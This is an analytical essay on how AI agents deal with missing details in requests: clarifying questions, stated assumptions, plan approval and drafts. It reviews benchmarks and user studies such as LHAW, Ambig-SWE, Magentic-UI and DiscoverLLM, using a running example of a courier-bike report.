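The biggest limitation of *IDRBench* for choosing between questions and stated assumptions is that its agents without questions never heard from the user at all, so some gain from asking was almost certain. A fairer comparison would use an agent that writes its report, lists its main assumptions at the top and revises the report after one reply from the same simulated user. If the revised report scored as well as the one written after questions, the argument for asking would depend on the time saved. *IDRBench* has nearly everything needed for this test.

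### Missing details in office work and programming

Reports are hard to score, but filling in a spreadsheet or repairing a program can be checked with tests that an agent either passes or fails. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such tasks in *LHAW* to find out which missing details matter. They took complete instructions from three sets of tests for agents (MCP-Atlas for using software tools, TheAgentCompany for office work and SWE-Bench Pro for repairing code) and removed one or two details from each instruction. One task was to colour a spreadsheet's header row sky blue, and the incomplete version left out the colour.

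Researchers ran agents on incomplete versions of tasks, then used the results to classify how serious each gap was. A gap was critical if every attempt failed, divergent if outcomes varied and some attempts succeeded, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded anyway. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks. Agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the original instructions, and their own instructions warned them that critical information might be missing.

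Here are the results for MCP-Atlas, averaged over five models. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Type of gap | Tasks | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50 | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 30 | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 20 | 94% | 94% |

The starting figure in the first row is low partly because the study used tasks that agents had already failed. Chance alone would raise such scores a little on a second try, but not by fifty points. In the last row, where agents could guess the missing detail, asking the user brought no gain on average.

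The gains were smaller on the other two sets. Average success rose from 30% to 37% on the office tasks and from 73% to 79% on the code repairs. The models differed widely on code repairs. GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, although it had the same warning about missing information.

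Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. Without questions, the model completed 39.3% of the checkpoints on MCP-Atlas.

| What the model heard about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoints completed |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | +16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | +23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | +23.8 points |
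| Sitting there waiting for questions | 266 | +25.6 points |

The model asked the busy user 124 questions, which brought 16.7 points. It asked the waiting user 142 more, which brought only another 8.9, so each extra question added less than half as much on average. The model evidently dropped its weaker questions when it had to ask fewer, so saying "I'm in meetings all day" in a request could be useful. But the busy user also got less complete work.

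When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail in a request with a vague phrase such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of tasks, compared with 29.6% when they deleted the detail. They suggest that vague wording leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. A manager who asks for bikes "at a reasonable price" might get a worse result than one who doesn't mention price.

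### Looking first and asking second

A coding agent can learn a lot by reading the code before asking the user anything. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this. It used GPT-4o to shorten the complete descriptions in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Agents tried to solve each problem with the full description, the short one alone, or the short one and a simulated user who had the full description. Agents in the last condition had to ask questions, because most of them otherwise didn't.

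Asking raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to the short text alone, which is about the same as going from solving 20% of the problems to solving 35%. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full text, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that their short versions contain fewer error messages and code snippets than vague problem reports written by real people. Agents given real reports would start with more information, so they would probably gain less from asking.

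The number of questions was again a poor measure of their value. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but by the researchers' measure they got nearly the same amount of new information. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately, and some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code. Even when the user told Qwen which files to change, it still searched for them.

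DeepSeek-V2's questions were often too technical for the simulated user to answer. For the courier report, a question like that would be "What battery capacity do you need, in watt-hours?" A manager may not be able to answer it, but she knows how far her couriers ride in a day, and the assistant can work out the capacity from that.

In a separate test, agents received either the full or the short description and could decide whether to ask questions. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short descriptions. When questions were described as critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the short descriptions and asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.

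Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used separate agents to look for missing information and to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system solved 69.4% of incomplete problems from SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The system asked little on simple problems and more on complex ones, as an assistant should, since users' patience is limited. One reason for the improvement may be that no single agent had to judge the request and do the work at the same time, which Matsnev's models had trouble doing.

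Splitting the work doesn't settle which questions to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a competing method that collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. The paper reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often missed necessary questions, and that its own method did best for all four coding agents tested, with at most five questions per task. In both this study and Edwards and Schuster's, the results come from the people who designed the method that did best.

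### Stated assumptions as "false confidence"

Pu and colleagues also had a language model label the mistakes agents made when asking questions. One label, "false confidence", applies when an agent makes an explicit or implicit assumption about missing information without seeking validation. An agent that writes "I have assumed that you want to buy" and carries on can therefore receive the same label as one that makes the same assumption silently.

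This is reasonable within *LHAW*, because an automatic grader checks the finished work and nobody reads the agent's notes and sends corrections. If the agent picks the wrong file name, the test fails even if the agent explains its choice clearly, so it should ask when the missing information is critical.

The label is too broad for judging an assistant with a real user. The manager can reply to an assumption only if she knows about it. The definition is also hard to apply to a sentence such as "I have assumed that you want to buy, so tell me if that's wrong", which does invite her to check the assumption. And an agent could receive the label for following Pu and colleagues' own instruction to make reasonable assumptions about minor details when users are busy. A fairer scheme would record whether the agent disclosed the assumption and whether the user could still easily correct it at that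 point. Under that scheme, a note before a half-hour search would be acceptable, but a note after a payment would not.

Another label, "upfront question dump", applies when an agent asks three or more questions at the beginning without exploring first. It is fair to criticize the lack of exploration, given what happened with Qwen. But the manager is most likely to be available at the beginning, and if the assistant explores for twenty minutes before asking, she may have left. Spending a minute on the company's website and any attached files is a sensible compromise.

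Combining several questions in one message also counts as a fault under the labels, and it was the most common one. The cost model suggested that combining questions is better, because each separate interruption takes up the manager's time. The results in *LHAW* give little reason to worry about combined questions. Averaged over the five models, faults in how agents worded their questions appeared in 67% of all runs with questions and 71% of those that failed. Asking too little appeared in 26% of all runs with questions and 48% of those that failed, and asking about the wrong thing appeared in 41% and 58%. Failed tasks may have been harder, but wrong or missing questions seem to do more harm than combined ones.

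### A correlation from Qwen's deep research

Qwen's deep research product, like ChatGPT's, asks clarifying questions before it starts. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) used a language model and human judges to assess these questions. They found that better questions correlated with better reports, but they don't report how strongly.

A correlation between good questions and good reports is weak evidence that the questions improve the reports, because several other things could produce it. A user who describes her problem carefully makes it easier both to ask a sensible question and to write a good report. A familiar subject would have the same effect, since a model that knows a lot about electric bikes can both ask about leasing and explain it. If the judges liked a fluent style, they may have rewarded it in both the questions and the report.

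An experimenter could test whether the questions themselves matter by randomly assigning good or poor questions to the same request and having the same user answer them. Deng and colleagues assume that the choice of questions matters, because their training method rewards a question for reducing uncertainty about the user's goal rather than for sounding fluent. But they designed the method for tasks such as changing an order or booking a service, which are much shorter than writing a report.

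### How many questions, and which ones

These studies support asking one to four questions in a single early round. In *IDRBench*, pausing once to ask at most two questions gave Llama most of its possible gain and Gemini somewhat less than half. In *LHAW*, agents that asked questions averaged between one and two per run. *Ambig-SWE* is at the upper end with four per problem, but its problem descriptions had lost a lot of technical detail. No study has varied how many questions real users were asked and counted how many users gave up, so the upper limit is mostly guesswork.

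To choose the questions, an assistant could borrow a formula from *LHAW*. Pu and colleagues used it to decide which details to remove from a task:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Each factor is 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value makes the task fail and 0.5 if it only makes the result worse. Guessability is 1 if the right value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could find it by looking, and 0 if someone has to tell the agent. For the courier request, the choice between buying and leasing gets a priority of 1, because a wrong guess would spoil the report and the answer isn't on the company's website. The budget also gets 1 if it determines which bikes the report covers. The country gets 0.5, because the assistant can find the company's address on the website and then doesn't need to ask. The intended reader gets 0.5, because a report written for the wrong person is still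 partly useful.

The formula needs two corrections before an assistant can use it for questions. It doesn't account for whether the user knows the answer, and asking about a budget the manager hasn't set is of little use, however critical the budget is. It also gives all failures the same weight, although a new budget might require only a new table while a switch to leasing requires new research. With those corrections, the question about leasing comes first. The order matters because a busy manager may answer only the first question.

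### When the user doesn't reply

The simulated users in *IDRBench*, *LHAW* and *Ambig-SWE* replied to every question, so these experiments did not test what happens when a manager sends a request and leaves for a two-hour meeting. If the assistant has a question for her, it can start with the work it would have to do whatever her answer, but after perhaps ten minutes it has to either stop or guess.

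For a report, the assistant should guess. Suppose the job takes half an hour. If the assistant waits, the manager returns to find a question and gets her report up to half an hour after replying. If it assumes she wants to buy and is right 80% of the time, the report is usually ready when she returns. In the other 20% of cases, she answers "lease" and waits about half an hour for a new version, which is about as long as she would have waited if the assistant hadn't guessed. The wasted work costs money, but the most expensive reports in *IDRBench* cost $2.22 on average.

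This works only if she notices that the question is still open. A finished report looks as if everything is settled, and she may start reading it without going back to the earlier message, so the assistant should repeat the question at the top, together with the assumption it made. If the next step is to order forty bikes, the assistant should wait for her answer, however long the meeting lasts.

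It can also announce the guess when it asks:

> Do you want to buy or lease the bikes? I'll start with the traffic rules, which you need either way. If I haven't heard from you in ten minutes, I'll assume you want to buy and say so at the top of the report.

The manager can now ignore the message if she wants to buy, but she has a reason to answer quickly if she wants to lease. Her silence is therefore slightly better evidence that the guess is right, although she may just be out with the couriers.

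## Showing a plan for approval before the work starts

After the manager answers the assistant's questions about the country and the budget, the assistant can still make mistakes in how it uses her answers. For example, it might look up the right country's rules but then rank the bikes by top speed. Plan review lets her see and change the steps before the work starts. Because the plan only outlines the steps, she can read it in a minute or two and correct it by changing a line of text.

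### What a plan for the courier report shows

> 1. Collect the Dutch rules for electric bikes from government websites.
> 2. Choose five cargo bikes between €3,000 and €5,000 from manufacturers' websites.
> 3. Compare the cost of owning each bike for five years, then its range, then its load.
> 4. Check the best two against published reviews.
> 5. Recommend the best bike and write a report for management.
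>
> [Approve] [Edit]

The manager can see the country, the type of bike, the price range and the sources. Step 2 relies on manufacturers, who have little reason to publish how often their batteries fail, and she may know a repair shop that keeps such figures. Her request wasn't ambiguous on this point, but she knows something about the method that the assistant doesn't. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official charger and changes the step.

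The plan also shows that the assistant will compare cost first. Because step 4 covers only the best two bikes, the assistant could rule out a slightly more expensive bike that never runs flat before reading any reviews of it.

The plan also shows that the assistant expects the user to buy, but only in the word "owning". Adding "I assume you will buy; a lease needs different figures" to step 3 would make the guess much easier to notice.

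The plan doesn't specify tone or depth, so the same five steps could lead to three pages or thirty. It also doesn't define "the best bike", which might be the cheapest to run, the one that spends the fewest days in the workshop, or the one the couriers like. A plan lists actions rather than standards for the result, so a manager can approve step 5 without knowing what the assistant means by "best". The assistant can define some standards in a line ("by 'best' I mean the lowest cost per delivery, and the report will be about four pages"), but tone is harder to describe in advance.

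Other assumptions arise only after the assistant has written the plan. The browser agent that treated a family as living outside Washington state made that guess when it reached a tick box on the aquarium's website, so a plan step such as "find the ticket prices" would have given no hint of it.

The expected-time model gives a rough estimate of how carefully the manager has to read the plan. For the guess about buying in the long report, suppose that reading the plan takes a minute and a half, correcting it takes one minute, and she notices only half of the wrong guesses. As before, she can still catch the others in the finished report. Her expected time is then 6.4 minutes, compared with 9.35 without a plan, and the plan saves time as long as she notices at least about one wrong guess in six. A direct question about leasing would take only two minutes, but the plan also lets her check the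 price range, the sources and the order of comparison.

### Coding agents that wait for approval

ChatGPT's deep research now shows an editable plan, and several coding agents have a mode built around one. According to xAI's documentation page *Plan Mode*, the company's coding agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan before it edits anything. It then opens a preview of the plan, which the user can approve. xAI recommends the mode for unclear requirements, ambiguous architecture and large restructurings, and the agent can switch to it on its own when a task looks ambiguous.

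xAI advises against it for obvious bug fixes, renaming and formatting, where there is little to misunderstand, and for pure research. The last exception makes sense inside a program, where reading the wrong files changes nothing and takes little time. It would be bad advice for the courier report, which is also research but takes half an hour to produce.

Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar arrangement for a coding agent that works with databases. In the ordinary mode, the agent starts implementing as soon as it receives a task. In plan mode, it can read files, search documentation and ask clarifying questions, but it can't modify anything. The user reviews the plan before the agent writes any code. Some agents in *Ambig-SWE* asked questions that the files already answered, and an agent in plan mode may avoid this because it looks through the files before it asks.

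Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show the user a plan before it starts work. According to an unofficial guide, The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Plan Mode Complete Guide 2026*, a typical plan lists the files that will change, the changes themselves, the tests to update, the risks and the order of operations. The user can open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, or send it back with comments. When she approves it, according to the guide, she also chooses whether to review each edit by hand or let the agent continue in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in auto mode a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, while in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

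So approving the plan may be the first of fifty checks or the only one before the work is finished. In course material on auto mode, Anthropic describes an engineer who works on the plan until it is right and then lets Claude apply every change without further prompts. The company expects this to become the default for routine work once other safeguards, such as automatic tests, are in place. Those tests can catch some of what a programmer missed in the plan. The courier manager has no similar safeguard, because no automatic test can detect that a report on buying should have been about leasing.

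### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the aquarium example, combines clarifying questions with plan review. Its lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in ordinary sentences. Mozannar and colleagues thought a plan written as a program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand. The user can edit the steps, describe a change in a message or ask for a new plan, and the agent starts work only when she accepts. If it later decides the plan has to change, it asks for approval again.

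*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) presents a related system that puts the plan inside a researcher's own document, where the researcher can take on some steps and leave others to the agent. For the courier report, the manager could take the step "find out from finance whether we can lease" and give the agent the rest. The plan can then include something she doesn't know yet, whereas if the assistant had asked her about it, she would have answered "I don't know".

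Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user helps Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that each have one correct answer. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had side information about each task, including a human-written plan for solving it. With a simulated user that had no side information but ran on a stronger model than the agent, it completed 42.6%.

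These figures combine the effect of plan review with other help from the simulated user, which also stepped in when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer itself in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none. If all those answers were correct and the agent would otherwise have failed, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 points gained. GAIA's questions are also fully specified, so the user contributed knowledge about how to solve them rather than missing details about what someone wanted.

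The interviews are more useful here. Twelve people, most of whom had recently used a research agent, spent an hour with the system and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out the aquarium prices. Before the work began, seven of them edited plans to include their own preferences. Several said that describing a plan was easy, and one found it easier to edit the agent's plan than to write one from scratch. For plan review to help with gaps, users need to add their preferences in this way, because the assistant can't look them up.

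But five people found the plans wordy or said that single steps combined several ideas, and three complained that the system didn't incorporate their changes. One participant said, "I'm generally quite lenient on the plans", explaining that they had never used the system and didn't know exactly how it worked. Another noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. In the cost model's terms, this person detected the problem but didn't correct it, so a detection rate can overstate how many errors a review removes.

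Plans also went out of date. Ten of the twelve participants hadn't foreseen every choice the agent would have to make, so they tried to change something while it was working, with mixed success. Five wanted more clarifying questions when a task left something out. For restaurant recommendations, one suggested that the agent ask about the budget and whether the user was vegan. Two said they would rather get several questions in one interruption than have them spread out. This supports grouping questions, but two people are too few to show that users generally prefer it.

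### When users edited good and bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether editing makes plans better, which interviews can't show. Its 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, for six simulated everyday tasks with no real payments or bookings. The experiment split them into four groups of 60 to 64 people, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct each of the assistant's actions during the work.

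The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5. Three of the original plans had flaws, and the other three were perfect. Each range in the table covers the two groups in that situation, one with control over the later actions and one without.

| Task | Quality of original plan | Quality when users could edit | Correct results, fixed plan | Correct results, editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
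| Pay off a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

On average, editing lowered the quality of the plans. Part of this was unavoidable, because nobody can improve a plan that already has the top score. But the TV repair plan had room for improvement and got significantly worse too. The actual drop may be larger, since He and colleagues excluded four participants as outliers for producing more than three low-quality plans.

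The currency task is the best evidence in favour of review. The user wanted two transactions, but the original plan put both into one step. The assistant carried out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. About 14 of the 121 participants who could edit the plan got the right result, compared with none of the 127 who couldn't. In the alarm task, by contrast, the original plan was correct, and the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 78% when participants could edit it.

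Across all six tasks, being able to edit the plan made no significant difference to the results. That average depends on the experimenters' choice of three good plans and three flawed ones, and it gives a missed currency trade the same weight as a missed alarm. A user might be quite happy to lose one alarm in seven to careless editing if editing also saved one large payment in nine.

The flaws also differ from those in the courier plan. The currency request was complete, but the plan broke a formatting rule that participants had learned from a tutorial. To fix it, they had to remember the rule and use a button for splitting steps. The courier manager has to notice that her plan assumes a purchase when she wants to lease, and she knows her own wishes better than these participants knew the assistant's format. She can also write "we lease" without following a format, so she is less likely to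 damage the rest of the plan.

He and colleagues also asked whether participants trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. They called trust calibrated when someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. For the three flawed plans, trust was calibrated in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. Across all six plans, the average was 50% or 51% in every group. Someone who trusted every plan would have scored 50% on the original plans.

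This measure is a little unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The credit card plan counted as flawed but led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The trip plan counted as perfect, so trust in it counted as "calibrated", but it led to the right result only 6% of the time when nobody was watching the assistant, mostly because the assistant picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency plan avoids this problem because it failed every time when nobody could edit it. Between 80% and 89% of the people who had to use it as written still trusted it.

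The trip also shows that a good plan doesn't guarantee a correct result. Of 717 cases with a perfect plan, 235 ended in a wrong result, usually because the assistant took an invalid action or got a detail wrong, such as a date. Letting users check individual actions raised success on the trip from 6% to 23%, and He and colleagues conclude that involving users during the work brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. A courier manager who approves "compare five cargo bikes" still can't be sure the assistant will copy the prices correctly.

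People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. One participant wrote that planning was challenging and that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

### Asking users what a plan assumes

If people approve plans because the plans look fine, designers can add features that they can't get past without thinking about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) call these features cognitive forcing functions, and compared different ones in an online experiment with 214 people from Britain and the United States.

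Every participant saw the same five writing tasks. The first, a short library notice, was a warm-up. The others were an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a clean-up of council minutes and a news summary. GPT-4o had written a plan and a matching draft for each task in advance. The experimenters had planted mistakes in three of the plans, and the drafts repeated them. The plan for the review analysis had a wrong step, the one for the minutes was missing a step, and the one for the summary had irrelevant steps.

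Participants looked at the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use. What came next depended on the group:

- **Assumption quiz (45 people):** they chose a step of the plan and said what the AI had probably assumed, either by picking from a list that included a false option or by writing their own answer. They had to do this for at least one step.
- **What-if questions (50 people):** they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
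- **Both (59 people):** the quiz, then the what-if questions.
- **Control (60 people):** they only clicked "Proceed".

Participants then rated the result again and wrote feedback to the AI. The researchers checked whether this feedback identified the planted mistake or, if there was no mistake, accepted the work. They counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance.

For the courier report, the quiz might ask which assumption step 3 depends on, with the options "the company will own the bikes" and "the couriers work at night". A manager who wants to lease could hardly choose the first option without noticing the problem. But asking "Do you want to buy or lease?" would take no longer, so a quiz makes sense only for assumptions the assistant hadn't thought to question.

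Overreliance was lowest with the assumption quiz and highest with the what-if questions, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The reported effect size implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points. No other pair of groups differed significantly after correction, including the quiz and control groups. The control group's rate was between those of the quiz and what-if groups, so part of the gap may exist because the what-if questions increased overreliance. The test also treated each participant's answers to the three flawed tasks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

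Ghosh and colleagues also accounted for repeated answers by fitting a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of each condition while allowing for differences between people and tasks. The model's outcome was accuracy, meaning correct feedback on both flawed and flawless work. Its results appear to be the reverse of the raw results.

| Condition | Rank in raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Accuracy if the model predicted mistakes |
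|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption quiz | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4 | 58% | 42% |

Taken literally, the model means that the quiz made people worse at judging the AI's work, with less than half the control group's odds of being right. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless call the model consistent with the raw results. Most likely, the model's outcome was coded the wrong way round, so that it predicted mistakes. Reversing the percentages restores the order in the raw results. The model also reverses the result for flawed tasks, on which participants were less accurate in the raw data but more accurate in the model. And Ghosh and colleagues interpret the low figure for the quiz as a reduced chance of judging *incorrectly*. But they never mention a reversed outcome, so this explanation remains a guess.

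Even if the guess is right, the comparison with the control group is still unclear. The model's estimate for the quiz has *p* = 0.002, but the paper's comparison of the same two groups, adjusted for multiple testing, has *p* = 0.33.

In the abstract, Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumption quiz "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the quiz led to less overreliance than what-if questions. It remains unclear whether the quiz reduces overreliance more than a plain "Proceed" button. The claim about cognitive load holds up better, at least in that the groups didn't differ significantly in overall workload, and people found the quiz less mentally demanding than both prompts together.

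The abstract also says that users found the what-if questions more helpful, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from the quiz's ratings. Only the combination scored higher than either alone, although it wasn't significantly better than any other condition at preventing overreliance. A product team that chose among these prompts by user ratings would probably pick the longest one and might gain nothing from it.

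Participants in this experiment judged the plan with the draft in front of them, so it didn't test approval before work begins. The draft may have drawn attention away from the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Five concentrated on the draft, and three went back to the plan only when they needed it. People shown only the plan may read it more closely, or they may approve it faster because they want to see the draft.

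Some interviewees did notice the kinds of problems that plan review is supposed to reveal. One had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin, and the quiz led them to see that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. Another found that a plan favoured one group's point of view, although the task hadn't asked for that.

### Who is responsible after "Approve"

If the manager presses "Approve", receives a report on buying and complains, the assistant can reply that step 3 said "the cost of owning", and her finance director may well agree. Her approval makes the assistant's guess look like her own decision, even if she never read past step 1.

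That is unfair when the plan is easy to approve unread, as most plans are. Its steps are numbered and sensibly worded, and assuming a purchase looks like a mistake only when someone compares it with what she wants. Her click doesn't show that she read the plan. It is somewhat better evidence of agreement than silence, since she had to do something, but the currency plan shows how many people will trust a plan that is certain to fail.

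It is reasonable to hold the manager responsible for choices that the plan stated in terms she could judge, such as the country and the price range. She shouldn't have to answer for how the assistant interpreted "best", or for a guess it made at a tick box twenty minutes later.

The assistant also shouldn't treat approval of a plan as permission for everything in it. In Magentic-UI, developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks the user before any action marked always irreversible, and a language model decides whether it has to ask before one marked possibly irreversible. If the courier plan ended with "order forty bikes", the agent would ask the manager again before placing the order, and by then she would have the report to judge it by.

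Critics of plan review could also argue that approving a plan without reading it is worse than having no plan, because it makes people careless later. In the cost model, suppose an undetected error wastes ten hours because the company acts on the report. Without a plan, a manager who notices 95% of wrong assumptions in the finished report loses 14.75 minutes on average. If she catches half of them in a plan, but approving it lowers her later detection rate to 60%, she loses 28.5 minutes. He and colleagues' data show little sign of such an effect. People who could edit plans were less confident in them than people who couldn't, and both groups judged the final results about equally well. But they were paid to judge those results, so they may have checked more carefully than a busy manager would.

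Defenders of plan review can reply that it is worthwhile even if the manager notices a wrong guess only now and then, because each catch saves her 45 minutes of rework. But for the courier report, she would have to catch more than one in six wrong guesses for the review to save time overall. In the currency task, the only one in which editing clearly helped, about one person in nine got the right result. At that rate, reviewing the plan would take the manager about half a minute more than it saved. For a job that takes three hours to redo, the review would be clearly worthwhile, because she would need to catch only about 4% of wrong guesses.

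One in nine is probably too low for a wrong guess about her own wishes. She doesn't need to learn a formatting rule to know that she wants to lease, and seven of the twelve people in the Magentic-UI interviews added their own preferences to plans. But nobody has measured the rate directly. A suitable experiment would use requests people had made for their own work, put a wrong guess about their wishes into half of the plans, and record how many they corrected before the work began. It would also need a group that received the same reports without seeing a plan.

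Until then, designers can make unread approval harder for the one or two choices that matter most. The courier plan could replace its single "Approve" button with two:

> [Approve, and compare the cost of buying] [Approve, and compare the cost of leasing]

The manager can still skip the other steps, but she can't start the work without choosing between buying and leasing. None of these experiments tested buttons like these. People might just press the first one, so the assistant would need to vary the order of the buttons to find out how often that happens.

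## When users learn what they want from a draft

The courier manager can approve a plan to "recommend the best bike" without knowing what she would count as best. Asking her a question might not have helped, because she could have answered "What tone should the report have?" with "professional", which fits almost any business report, and still disliked the first page.

The user knows some of her preferences but hasn't stated them. For example, she has wanted to lease for months but didn't type it, so the assistant can find out by asking one question.

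A user recognises some of her preferences only when she sees them in a draft. For example, she doesn't yet have the words to describe the opening she wants, so asking her an open question about it yields little. But she knows that "Electric bikes represent an exciting opportunity" is wrong and that "Each van loses 40 minutes a day looking for parking" is right.

A draft can also create a preference. Suppose it recommends a three-month trial with ten bikes. The user had never considered a trial, and now she wants one. If the draft had recommended replacing every van, she might have been just as happy with that.

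Recognising a preference and acquiring one may well feel the same to her. To distinguish them, a researcher could show half of a large group of managers a draft that recommends a trial and the other half a draft that recommends replacing every van. If all the managers already had a preference that either draft would reveal, both halves would want the trial equally often. If 70% of the first half wanted it and 30% of the second, which draft they saw would have determined the preference of about 40% of the managers, assuming that nobody rejected an option because the draft recommended it.

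### A simulated user who cannot answer yet

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed DiscoverLLM, a method for training AI assistants to work with users whose preferences are still forming. They describe someone who asks for a personal essay, finds the first version wrong and can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind of unique tone, and the user doesn't know. The user has to see one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant before realising that the essay should be personal but restrained.

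The method represents such a person as a simulated user with a tree of intents, which are requirements for the result. General intents are at the top and more specific ones below. For the courier report, "something my director will act on" might lead to "a small first step" and then to "a three-month trial with ten bikes". The simulated user can discover an intent only after discovering the one above it, and can ask only for what it has discovered. In symbols,

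*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*i* ∈ *N*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*a*ₜ, *i*) = 1}

Here *I*ₜ is the set of intents discovered by turn *t*, *N*(*I*ₜ) contains the undiscovered intents directly below them, and φ is 1 if the assistant's reply *a*ₜ engages with intent *i*. A draft engages with an intent by satisfying it, and a question or suggestion does so by raising it specifically. "What should the report recommend?" engages with no intent, but "Would you like to start with a trial?" can work as well as a draft that proposes one. Under this model, specific replies therefore do better than vague ones, whether they are drafts or questions.

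Near misses, options that are related but wrong, also help users discover an intent. Each one adds 0.25 to a score. When the score passes a threshold, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1, the intent moves one step, from undiscovered to emerging (the user can hint at it but can't state it) or from emerging to discovered. Three near misses in one reply therefore move an undiscovered intent forward 75% of the time. The simulator assumes that people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want, which gives replies with several options a built-in advantage.

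During training, a reply earns one point for each newly discovered intent, minus a penalty for length:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × tokens above 250, 1)

A 450-token reply that reveals two intents earns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Because the penalty never exceeds 1, a twenty-page draft that revealed two preferences would earn the same as a one-line suggestion that revealed one, even though the manager would need far longer to read the draft.

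Kim and colleagues generated training conversations in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini each proposed a reply at every turn, and the higher-reward reply continued the conversation. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, first to imitate the winning replies and then to produce them rather than the losing ones. They also trained one version of Qwen directly in conversations with the simulated user.

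### What DiscoverLLM was compared with

The comparison included the unchanged models, with and without a prompt telling them to help users discover what they want. It also included CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to work with users through follow-ups and clarifying questions. Each model had five turns with simulated users based on 100 existing texts or drawings per category. The table gives the percentage of intents discovered, excluding intents that all or none of the models found.

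| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama with prompt | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, unchanged | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with prompt | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

DiscoverLLM beat the best alternative by four to seven points in four of the six comparisons, by 1.7 in one, and not at all in technical writing with Llama. The courier report is probably closest to technical writing, so any gain on it might depend on the model.

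CollabLLM and Llama with the prompt both did worse than unchanged Llama in every category. Kim and colleagues explain that both mainly asked questions the simulated user couldn't answer, whereas Qwen with the prompt offered concrete options. The simulator makes this result likely, because its user can't answer open questions about intents it hasn't discovered yet. *IDRBench* had the opposite bias, since its simulated user could look up every answer in a finished report. The courier manager is somewhere in between, because she can answer a question about leasing but not one about tone.

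The Qwen model that discovered the most in creative writing had the most even mix of revising a single version and offering options or questions. Unchanged Qwen kept revising a single version, while a Qwen trained only to imitate the winning replies often offered options or questions for three turns in a row. A mix makes sense because a manager who has picked the trial may need to read a full version before she realises that three months is too short.

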